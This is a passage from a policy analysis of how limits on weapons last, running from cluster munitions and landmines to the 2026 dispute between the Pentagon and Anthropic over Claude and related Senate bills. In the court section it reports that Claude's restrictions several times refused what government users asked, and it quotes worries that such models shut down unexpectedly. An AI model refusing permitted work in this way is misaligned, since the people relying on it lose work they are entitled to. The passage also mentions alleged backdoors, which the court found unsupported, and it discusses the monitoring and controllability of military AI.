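American forces had used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in Yemen in 2009, according to The Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2020), but the Pentagon wanted to keep them for a possible large war, such as one with North Korea. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, thought keeping the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap". That gap was predictable, since the Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that the Pentagon had no program to develop affordable, highly reliable replacements.

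Boone also thought the new memo mostly kept the 2008 policy, and he was partly right, because new cluster munitions still had to meet the 1% limit or have advanced safety features. The Pentagon had also destroyed munitions containing about 407 million submunitions since 2008, while the 29 countries that had finished destroying their stocks under the ban had together destroyed about 175 million. But the United States started with far more, and it would probably have scrapped many old munitions anyway.

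The limit on buying cluster munitions lasted longer than the limit on using them. A military service that couldn't buy a cluster munition could buy a different weapon, but the 2018 deadline would have stopped it from using weapons it already owned.

### The export limit and Ukraine

Congress wrote the same 1% limit into law for exports, starting with the foreign aid spending act for fiscal 2008. The Congressional Research Service quotes a later version, which requires submunitions to meet the limit "across the range of intended operational environments". The recipient must also agree not to use them where civilians are known to be present. Shanahan promised in his memo to transfer cluster munitions only as the law allowed.

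The 1% limit on exports, which was set by statute, therefore stayed in place after 2017, while the 1% limit on use, which was set by memo, lost its deadline. This is good evidence that a limit's legal rank affects whether it lasts, because the two limits had nearly the same wording. The comparison is imperfect, since an export limit takes no weapons away from American forces. In April 2017, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill to put the limit on use into law as well, but Congress didn't pass it.

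In July 2023, Ukraine was running short of artillery shells, and President Biden agreed to send it cluster munitions. The Pentagon said their dud rate was no higher than 2.35%, which is more than twice the legal limit for exports. That limit had no waiver of its own, so Biden used section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which lets a president set aside restrictions on aid for national security. By October 2024 the United States had announced at least seven transfers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025).

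A thousand artillery shells with 72 submunitions each would leave 720 duds at the legal limit, about 1,700 at the Pentagon's figure for the Ukraine shells, and about 10,000 at the 14% rate from the Army's study. The export law still had some effect, because officials had to state a dud rate and justify the exception publicly, and Ukraine promised in writing not to use the shells in cities.

### The cluster munition ban

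The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its parties to use, make, transfer or stockpile the weapons. None of its 112 parties is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions after joining, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Germany destroyed 573,000 cluster munitions, and France withdrew an artillery shell with self-destructing submunitions, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009).

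The treaty has no maximum dud rate. Mark Hiznay, a campaigner interviewed by Cassanos, argued that failure rates in the field are always higher than manufacturers claim, so a ban is "inherently stronger than a purely technical solution". Instead, Article 2 exempts a munition only if it has all five of these features:

- fewer than ten submunitions
- submunitions that each weigh more than four kilograms
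- submunitions that each detect and engage a single target
- an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- an electronic feature that deactivates duds

An inspector can check most of this list by examining the weapon, without a test range. The German SMArt 155 is one exempt weapon. Its submunitions look for a vehicle below them and fire at it. The treaty therefore allows some weapons that find their own targets but bans simpler ones that explode wherever they land.

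The treaty has done less to restrain countries outside it. In 2008, Marc Garlasco, a military analyst at Human Rights Watch, predicted that once the treaty took effect, only a pariah state would use cluster munitions. Mines Action Canada lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users in the latest reporting period, and none of them is a party. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and the United States has hired an Israeli company to produce more. The parties' clean record may partly reflect who joined, since the United States, Russia, China and Israel all stayed out.

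Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, citing the threat from Russia, and its withdrawal took effect on March 6, 2025, after the required six months. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch. Lithuania needed a vote of its parliament to leave, while the Pentagon needed only Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan's signature to drop its deadline for meeting a limit on dud rates. Under Article 20 of the convention, if a country is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. A country that wants to be free of the ban during a war must therefore complete its withdrawal before the war starts.

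Governments also tried to negotiate a less restrictive treaty on cluster munitions. The United States supported a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have regulated the weapons without banning them all, but the talks failed in November 2011. Only the ban became a treaty, though it was easier to adopt. The countries that wrote it could proceed without those that objected, while the protocol needed every participating country to agree.

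### Mines at sea and on land

The oldest test-like limit covered here is in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, on naval mines. Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person laying them loses control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention doesn't set an allowable failure rate or provide for inspectors. Article 6 requires countries without mines that meet these rules to convert their old ones "as soon as possible", but sets no fixed deadline.

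Navies had good reason to accept this rule, because a drifting mine is as dangerous to the fleet that laid it as to the enemy. But the convention applied only if every country in a war had joined, and Russia had not, so it didn't formally bind anyone in the First World War. The convention is still in force, but live contact mines have drifted through later wars, including in the Persian Gulf in 1991 and the Black Sea in 2022.

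The 1996 protocol on landmines, also attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical limits. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of antipersonnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could fail to self-destruct in the first month, but at most ten could still work after four months. If 1,000 did fail, a backup feature, such as a battery that runs down, would have to disable at least 990 of them.

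The stricter limit, 1 in 1,000, is the same as the attack drone's, and testers could run all the trials at the same time. But the protocol doesn't require anyone outside the army that owns the mines to check that they meet the limits. It also lets armies use long-lasting mines inside fenced, marked and monitored areas, and it gave countries up to nine years to make old mines comply.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids all antipersonnel mines, including those that self-destruct reliably. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, many of which their armies considered useful. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine couldn't legally leave during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty doesn't provide for.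 More than 160 countries remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to a Human Rights Watch summary in Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania’s departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers*.

The five countries that left the 1997 mine ban are still bound by the 1996 protocol. This is the best comparison available, because the two treaties cover the same weapon and date from a year apart, and it favors the test requirement. But the protocol also required much less. A country could comply while keeping most of its ability to lay mines, so it had little reason to leave.

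American policy on antipersonnel mines shows a similar pattern at a lower legal rank:

| Year | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| 2004 | President Bush ends the use of long-lasting mines after 2010 but keeps those that self-destruct |
| 2014 | President Obama bans all antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | President Trump's administration allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
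| 2022 | President Biden restores the ban outside Korea |
| 2024 | Biden sends Ukraine mines that stop working when their batteries run down |
| 2025 | Defense Secretary Hegseth cancels the 2022 policy |

Presidents adopted or dropped the ban on mines outside Korea depending on their party, while the requirement that mines self-destruct or deactivate lasted through four presidencies, from Bush to Biden. This is also evidence for the test requirement, but it may have lasted partly because a treaty backed it and not the ban. The United States ratified the 1996 protocol in 1999, so a president who wanted to scatter long-lasting mines would have had to break or leave the treaty.

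### Blinding lasers

A ban can last when armies have little use for what it forbids. In October 1995, countries adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That month, the United States cancelled its program to develop a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. A Chinese company had advertised a portable laser for injuring eyes earlier that year, but China later joined the protocol. No army is known to have used a weapon that the protocol forbids.

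Article 4 of the ban on blinding lasers treats a victim as seriously disabled if vision in both eyes is worse than 20/200, meaning the person has to be within 20 feet to see what someone with normal vision sees from 200. This figure only defines the injury, and a laser can't become legal by passing a test.

The Red Cross and other campaigners stressed the horror of deliberately blinding people, and soldiers had reason to fear a weapon that could blind them from a distance. Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban. It covers only lasers designed to blind, so they kept their laser rangefinders and the dazzlers that impair vision temporarily, and they could still stop enemy soldiers by shooting them. Few armies had bought blinding lasers by 1995, so there were no large stocks to defend, and no commander seems to have badly wanted one in any war since. The protocol has lasted through great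 advances in laser technology, but it has faced little of the wartime pressure that broke up the consensus on landmines.

### Nuclear weapons that must not explode by accident

American safety criteria for nuclear weapons show that a numerical limit can last for decades without being written into law. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Two months later Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits in a letter. Before a weapon receives the signal to arm, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in a million in each accident.

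Under the zero-failure rule, it would take about three million staged crashes and fires to demonstrate the accident limit, and three billion weapon lifetimes to demonstrate the lifetime limit. Engineers therefore designed weapons whose safety they could analyze part by part. A "strong link" keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a signal pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a vital part that fails early in a fire, so that the weapon stops working before the strong link can melt. Engineers can test each part in heat and crashes, then calculate the risk for the whole weapon. Because much of the proof comes from analysis, the criteria are a looser kind of test requirement. The result depends on the parts failing independently, so the designers kept them physically separate from the rest of the electronics.

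The limits still guide American warhead design, but they took a long time to change the weapons in service. The first bomb with the full set of new safety features entered the stockpile in 1977, and many older weapons without them stayed for years. In 1990, a panel of physicists advising Congress was still worried about some of those older weapons. As with cluster munitions, the standard was much easier to apply to new weapons than to old ones.

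The safety criteria for U.S. nuclear weapons had strong support because an accident would most likely kill Americans or their allies. The nuclear laboratories also employed specialists whose job was to meet the limits, and a bomb that might detonate in storage rarely gives a commander any advantage in battle. Officers worried that extra safety devices might stop a weapon from working when they needed it, but engineers could largely solve that problem without weakening the limits.

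### What the comparison can support

The nine limits below include only the main American policies:

| Limit | Wording | Legal rank | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting naval mines, 1907 | Test (design rule) | Treaty | Two world wars and later conflicts | In force, with poor compliance |
| Nuclear weapon safety, 1968 | Test | Policy | Cost of replacing old weapons | Still in use, but slow to reach the whole stockpile |
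| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prohibition | Treaty | Better lasers, but little military demand | No known use |
| Scattered landmines, 1996 | Test | Treaty | War in Ukraine | Still binds the five countries that left the 1997 ban |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Prohibition | Treaty | Threat from Russia | Five withdrawals, more than 160 parties left |
| US use of cluster munitions, 2008 | Test | Policy | No replacements ready, possible large war | Deadline dropped in 2017 |
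| US exports of cluster munitions, from fiscal 2008 | Test | Statute | Ukraine's shortage of shells | Survived the 2017 memo but set aside for Ukraine |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Prohibition | Treaty | Threat from Russia | One withdrawal, no confirmed use by parties |
| US antipersonnel mines outside Korea, 2014 | Prohibition | Policy | Changes of government | Dropped in 2020, restored in 2022, dropped again in 2025 |

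A ban can outlast a test requirement. The Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline it had set for cluster munitions, while the ban adopted in 2008, the same year as the Pentagon's policy, remains in force. A ban can also last when the weapon is useful. Germany and France gave up cluster munitions and have not gone back to them.

The cases can't show how much difference wording makes on average. The laser ban and the nuclear criteria are in the table because they lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often such limits fail. The other outcomes aren't independent, and a large part of the evidence comes from one war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to the withdrawals from both bans and the exception to the export limit, and Lithuania left two treaties for much the same reason.

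Whether a limit is a treaty or a policy explains some of the pattern. Later officials ended two of the three policies in the table with a signature, one a test requirement and the other a prohibition, while every treaty is still in force. But the nuclear criteria are a policy and have lasted more than half a century, and treaties survive partly because countries that dislike them don't join.

Military usefulness explains how long limits on weapons last at least as well as the limits' wording or legal status does. The limits on blinding lasers and accidental nuclear explosions barely restrict what armies can do in battle, and both have lasted despite differing in wording and legal status. Cluster munitions and landmines are useful against a large invading army, and limits on them weakened when governments began to fear an invasion. Landmines still provide some evidence that test requirements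 last longer than bans of the same legal status, but this may be because test requirements let armies keep more of what they want.

The 2018 deadline is probably the most relevant warning for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted fewer duds and could manage the number of trials, but it owned huge stocks that failed the standard and had too few replacements. An army that bought a million attack drones before setting an error limit could easily have the same problem.

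## The dispute over limits on military AI in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon disputed a limit on autonomous weapons that a supplier, Anthropic, had put in its terms of use. Governments had written the earlier limits on mines, cluster munitions and lasers. Anthropic's large language model, Claude, writes text and computer code and can carry out tasks with little supervision. US defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024.

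Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It based the first refusal mainly on reliability and the second on rights, so the dispute is a rough test of both ways of arguing for a limit.

### The two refusals

Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited both uses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first the Pentagon didn't treat these terms as a danger. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while they were discussing a wider rollout, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

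According to TechCentral.ie, the company said that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was "a violation of fundamental rights". A more reliable model would remove the first objection but not the second.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't ask for a permanent ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026), he wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models reliable enough, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted. He also argued that, without proper oversight, the models can't be trusted to show the critical judgment that professional troops show every day (quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

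Amodei used moral language too. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, and in a January essay he called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official who had read the essay could reasonably doubt that a good test result would have settled the dispute.

The limit was a flat prohibition justified by a reliability argument, not a test requirement, because it specified no error rate, no trials and nobody to judge the results. A test requirement might have barred Claude from selecting and engaging targets until testers accepted by both sides had shown a false engagement rate below 1 in 1,000. The dispute therefore shows how well a reliability argument protects a limit, but not how the Pentagon would have treated a test requirement.

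Anthropic also had no way to enforce the limit. The court found that the limit was purely contractual and that the company couldn't see how the military used Claude.

### What "fully autonomous" covers

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official behind the 2023 directive, agrees with Anthropic about the technology. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, he called the company "probably correct about the limits of large language models" in autonomous weapons. Even if engineers could fit such a model into a weapon, he finds it hard to imagine the weapon passing the Pentagon's own review. He added that working out how to test language models for safety-critical uses is challenging. The operational test office's 2024 manual leaves language models out for now. If Horowitz is right, Anthropic's clause and the Pentagon's review would currently keep Claude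 out of the same weapons.

He objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because "nobody knows what they mean" by it. Amodei's statement describes them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. It is unclear whether that includes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships. When too many missiles are coming in, a sailor can switch on an algorithm that selects and shoots at them. In that mode, the Phalanx is autonomous under Directive 3000.09, which has no separate category for "fully" autonomous weapons. But the sailor who switched it on may still count as a human in the loop. About 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons of some kind since the 1980s, and Anthropic presumably didn't mean to condemn all of them.

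Horowitz also thought the dispute was unnecessary, because as far as he knew the Pentagon wasn't asking for weapons run by Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that the department was using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

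Parnell's assurance is hard to take literally because the Department of War is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its January strategy also includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Anthropic had some reason to ask, although the project may keep a person at the decisive step.

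### "Any lawful use"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the Pentagon's position before the talks broke down. The strategy he signed on January 9 required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The "any lawful use" standard leaves autonomous weapons almost unrestricted, because no American statute bans them. Directive 3000.09 is only a policy, and the department can rewrite it, so a supplier that accepts the standard depends on the department to keep its own rules.

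The Pentagon had a good argument against giving Anthropic a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but commanders would not want to call a software company during a battle, and voters can't remove its executives. Under Directive 3000.09, the Deputy Secretary of Defense decides whether to exempt a weapon from senior review in urgent cases.

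At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would ever hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

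After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations followed in March under two laws. One, passed in 2010, was meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage a sensitive military computer system.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The California court found no support for these claims in the government's record. Once Claude is running on military systems, it doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before the military uses it, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of people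 and other models. The government never explained why such tests would miss the flaws Michael feared. The department already had tests relevant to its main worry, but it cut off Anthropic instead of relying on them.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law sends challenges to a different one.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked the measures while the case continued |
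| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law, passed in 2018 |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Struck down the 2010-law designation and blocked the wider bans |
| September 25 | Washington | Upheld the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI. She pointed out that Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat in his March 2 memo, then sent it new contract language on March 4 and written, "I think we are very close here."

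According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority on the Washington court instead found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such incident, at a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

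According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic had argued that Claude was too unreliable to choose targets, and the Pentagon replied, in effect, that Anthropic's restrictions made the model unreliable in combat. A soldier who wants a weapon that works can mainly mean one that never refuses an order. Testers could have measured both problems by counting how many wrong targets Claude chose in 1,000 trials and how many lawful orders it refused.

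The designation that the Washington court upheld keeps Claude out of the military's systems and its contractors' work on those systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to agree, but it had not decided by late November.

Neither case depended on whether Claude can safely choose targets. Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't restore the limit because, as Lin noted, the department is free to choose its AI suppliers. A contract clause has less authority than even a policy memo, and it lasts only while both sides want the contract.

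### What OpenAI's contract adds

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including a ban on using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language on the same page sets a narrower limit. It permits "all lawful purposes" and addresses weapons in two sentences.

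The first sentence provides that "The AI System will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". With that condition, the sentence prohibits very little, because a commander can satisfy the human judgment clause of Directive 3000.09 by sending out an approved drone that picks its own targets. The department's published policy appears to require stronger human control for few, if any, conventional weapons.

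The second sentence is a test requirement that cites DoD Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. Before the military deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, it must put them through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments to make sure that they work properly.

While the directive stays as it is, the second sentence mostly repeats a duty the Pentagon already has. It would matter more if the Pentagon loosened the directive, as it could in the update that the President ordered in June. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the policies "as they exist today", and that the military would therefore still have to meet the 2023 standards when using its models. The date in the clause supports that reading. But the published language doesn't rule out later changes taking effect, and the Pentagon could argue that "per" only names the directive as the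 source of the duty, so that the duty would end if the directive did. The first sentence has no date, so its ban would probably cover fewer cases if a new policy required human control in fewer cases.

If OpenAI is right that the 2023 testing standard is fixed, the Deputy Secretary could rewrite the directive but would still owe OpenAI the tests. That would be a real gain, but the standard would have no pass mark, and the published clause doesn't mention senior review. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might hesitate to do that over a disputed test.

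OpenAI's technical limits may be more effective than its wording. Its models run only in data centers, not on weapons, and OpenAI keeps control of its own safety software and has cleared staff involved. Horowitz found the distinction between data centers and weapons fairly persuasive, because an autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link. But a model in a data center could still choose targets for simple guided missiles, and Bondar and Mande want to count that kind of software as an autonomous weapon. OpenAI would have to detect that use through its own monitoring.

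The Pentagon evidently didn't object to every limit written as a prohibition, because it also accepted one from OpenAI. Under language added on March 2, the military may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban is qualified by that word and by the preceding phrase "consistent with applicable laws," so Anthropic might not have been satisfied with it. Still, the Pentagon agreed to it a few days after punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on its own surveillance ban.

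### Two presidential memoranda

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework that listed prohibited uses of AI. President Trump rescinded both in June 2026 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 keeps the language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops several layers of review before deployment.

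| Subject | 2024 memorandum and framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use them | No specific rule |
| AI estimates of civilian casualties before a strike | Forbidden without rigorous testing and trained human oversight | No specific rule |
| Civil liberties | Specific forbidden uses, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
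| Testing | Required, with several layers of review | Required, with methods still to be written |
| Accountability | Human accountability | Commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible |

Specific test requirements and ethical prohibitions both disappeared, while general language of each kind survived, so the comparison doesn't show that test language outlasts ethical language. Trump's memorandum still contains prohibitions, though they are broader and cover fewer subjects. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to rights. The 2024 rule on casualty estimates, the part of the list closest to the problem of autonomous targeting, was a test requirement, and it disappeared along with the bans.

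The new memorandum requires the military's AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor the system and take corrective action. An officer who can watch a swarm of drones and call it back has control in this sense without approving any of its targets. The memorandum does not specify how quickly the officer must be able to act or how often the recall must work.

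The standard test methods that the memorandum required still don't seem to be public. The agencies only had to submit them to two White House officials by October 3, so they may have met the deadline, but outsiders can't tell whether the methods include pass marks.

Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum sets no comparable penalty for fielding a system that has done badly in tests. The rule on suppliers could conflict with OpenAI's deal, since a company that controls its own safety software can presumably block some uses.

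### The board that can waive tests

The January strategy goes further than the memorandum in treating tests as a source of delay. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. Its Barrier Removal Board may waive non-statutory requirements, but the strategy doesn't specify which ones, so the power appears to cover the operational test office's manuals as well as the directive's testing clauses.

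The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board. The same official oversees how thresholds for unintended engagements are set under Directive 3000.09, and is one of three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. In early 2026 this was Emil Michael, who was also telling Anthropic to drop its limit on autonomous weapons. One person could influence the acceptable error rate, help approve the weapon's development and lead the effort to remove rules that slow it down. Michael might do all three jobs conscientiously, but a test requirement needs to be overseen by someone who gains nothing when a weapon passes quickly.

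Hegseth's strategy supports some kinds of testing. It gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning that a model answers truthfully and without ideological tuning, and made these benchmarks a main criterion for buying AI. The Pentagon's leaders set no similar deadline for measuring how often AI picks the wrong target.

The Pentagon also moved against the offices that work on preventing civilian deaths. In March 2025, news organizations reported plans to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how military operations harm civilians and how to reduce that harm. Congress had required the department to run such a center, so Hegseth couldn't lawfully abolish it on his own. But the law doesn't guarantee the center enough staff, just as it doesn't for the operational test office. Testers can measure how often a drone hits the wrong vehicle on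 a range, but they need somebody to investigate strikes in war to find out whether the range results match what happens in combat.

### Why the test language survived

Testing is one of the few limits that almost everyone in the dispute accepted. Anthropic wanted reliable models, OpenAI's contract cites the directive's testing rules, and Trump's memorandum requires testing and validation. This fits the idea that soldiers' interest in weapons that work helps testing requirements survive a change of government.

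A less flattering explanation is that the language survived because it did not stop anything. The directive sets no passing score, no weapon is publicly known to have failed its senior review, and the new test methods are not public. A general who wants a drone quickly has little reason to oppose a requirement for "rigorous" testing if someone else in the Pentagon decides what "rigorous" means. On this view, the 2024 rule on casualty estimates was more vulnerable to opposition because it prohibited a particular use until testing was complete.

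The Pentagon seems to have objected to Anthropic's two restrictions more because it didn't control them than because of their practical effect. By its own account, they didn't stop anything it planned to do, yet it went to great lengths to get rid of them. The Pentagon writes and interprets its own testing rules and can waive them, whereas Anthropic controlled the restrictions. The Pentagon might have fought just as hard if Anthropic had demanded a measured error rate and claimed the right to decide whether Claude had met it.

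Anthropic's argument from reliability didn't keep the dispute out of politics. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". This may be partly because Anthropic also refused surveillance uses on grounds of rights. Schneider suspected that surveillance was the real obstacle, since the two sides could have reached a vague compromise on weapons. If so, a company that argued only from reliability might have done better. OpenAI's experience offers some support for this, but OpenAI also accepted use for "all lawful purposes", so its success may have had more to do with leaving the final decision to the Pentagon.

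## How a test requirement can be written to resist waiver

A test requirement would be harder for the Pentagon to waive if Congress wrote it into law and left fewer decisions to the officials who want the weapon. In June 2026, senators made several proposals to put rules on autonomous weapons into law. None of the four below sets a maximum error rate.

### Four Senate proposals

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2. Senators Mark Kelly of Arizona and Adam Schiff of California followed with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (the HALO Act), respectively.

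The Armed Services Committee put its own framework into section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's draft defense bill. Most of it follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association, but it also takes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Kelly, another Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly added the provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

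| | Kelly | Schiff | Gillibrand | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Realistic trials, with a team trying to fool the weapon | Realistic trials, with civilians present | Realistic trials for weapons exempt from the ban and for other high-risk AI | Realistic trials, whatever route the program takes |
| Prohibition | Only on fielding without a certificate | Choosing new targets after losing contact; removing humans from nuclear decisions | Most autonomous weapons; AI that picks nuclear targets or launches | AI deciding on a nuclear launch; lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment |
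| Who certifies | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Three senior officials | Defense Secretary, for exempt weapons | One Under Secretary, or someone the Defense Secretary picks |
| Who may waive | Nobody | Nobody, but the Pentagon may report reasons to keep a weapon that breaks the rules | Congress, for three years at a time | Nobody by name, but a clause protects rapid wartime deployment |
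| Reports to Congress | Twice a year, for about six years | Twice a year, listing weapons that don't comply | 30 days before fielding an exempt weapon | Once a year until 2037 |

Kelly's bill is the only one that would let the independent tester block a weapon. But the certificate is mandatory only for weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", so a military service might avoid it by having somebody watch a drone's video. The Director would also judge reliability by the Pentagon's standards, which could be low.

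Schiff's bill includes a ban that reads like an engineering rule. If an uncrewed weapon loses its radio link, it may not attack anything an operator hadn't already selected. Even the well-tested drone described in the first section would not be allowed to choose its own targets when the enemy jammed it.

The bill is less clear about weapons already in service. The Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of any that broke the rules, but each weapon's repair plan would have to include any justification for its continued use. Officials would probably treat that justification as a waiver. Software whose only purpose is to identify potential targets would be exempt from most of the bill's rules, but would still have to be tested.

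Gillibrand's bill comes closest to an ethical prohibition. It would bar the Pentagon from even developing autonomous weapons outside a few mostly defensive categories unless Congress agreed. A semi-autonomous drone would lose its exemption if it had a mode intended for autonomous attack, so a service couldn't stockpile such drones and promise to leave that mode off.

To get permission for anything else, the Defense Secretary would have to explain why a semi-autonomous weapon couldn't do the job and set limits on targets, place and time. The request would not have to include test results. Because the ban covers development, Congress might have to vote before engineers had built anything to test.

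### The committee's framework

The committee text fixes the biggest gap in the present testing laws. Its tests would apply regardless of a weapon's acquisition pathway or whether the operational test office already oversees it, so a $2,000 drone would no longer avoid testing because it is cheap. The text also covers AI that helps validate targets or decide whether to attack them.

The framework would change the existing senior review considerably, although the Arms Control Association describes the framework as codifying it. Directive 3000.09 requires three approvals at each stage. The committee would require one, from either the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering or the Defense Secretary's designee, and the approver would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Under Secretary also runs the board that waives tests.

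The review before fielding covers training, safety features, legal advice and monitoring, but not test results. A separate part requires the Director to "ensure" that the weapon works in realistic conditions, but nothing explicitly bars fielding the weapon before the Director has done this.

Three other passages could let the small attack drone through:

- A weapon isn't autonomous merely because its guidance tracks "a target class" that an operator designated before launch. A service could argue that "enemy trucks" is a target class. Directive 3000.09 accepts only a particular group of targets.
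- Each approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". A drone with monthly updates could go through 36 versions on one approval.
- Nothing in the section may prevent "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war.

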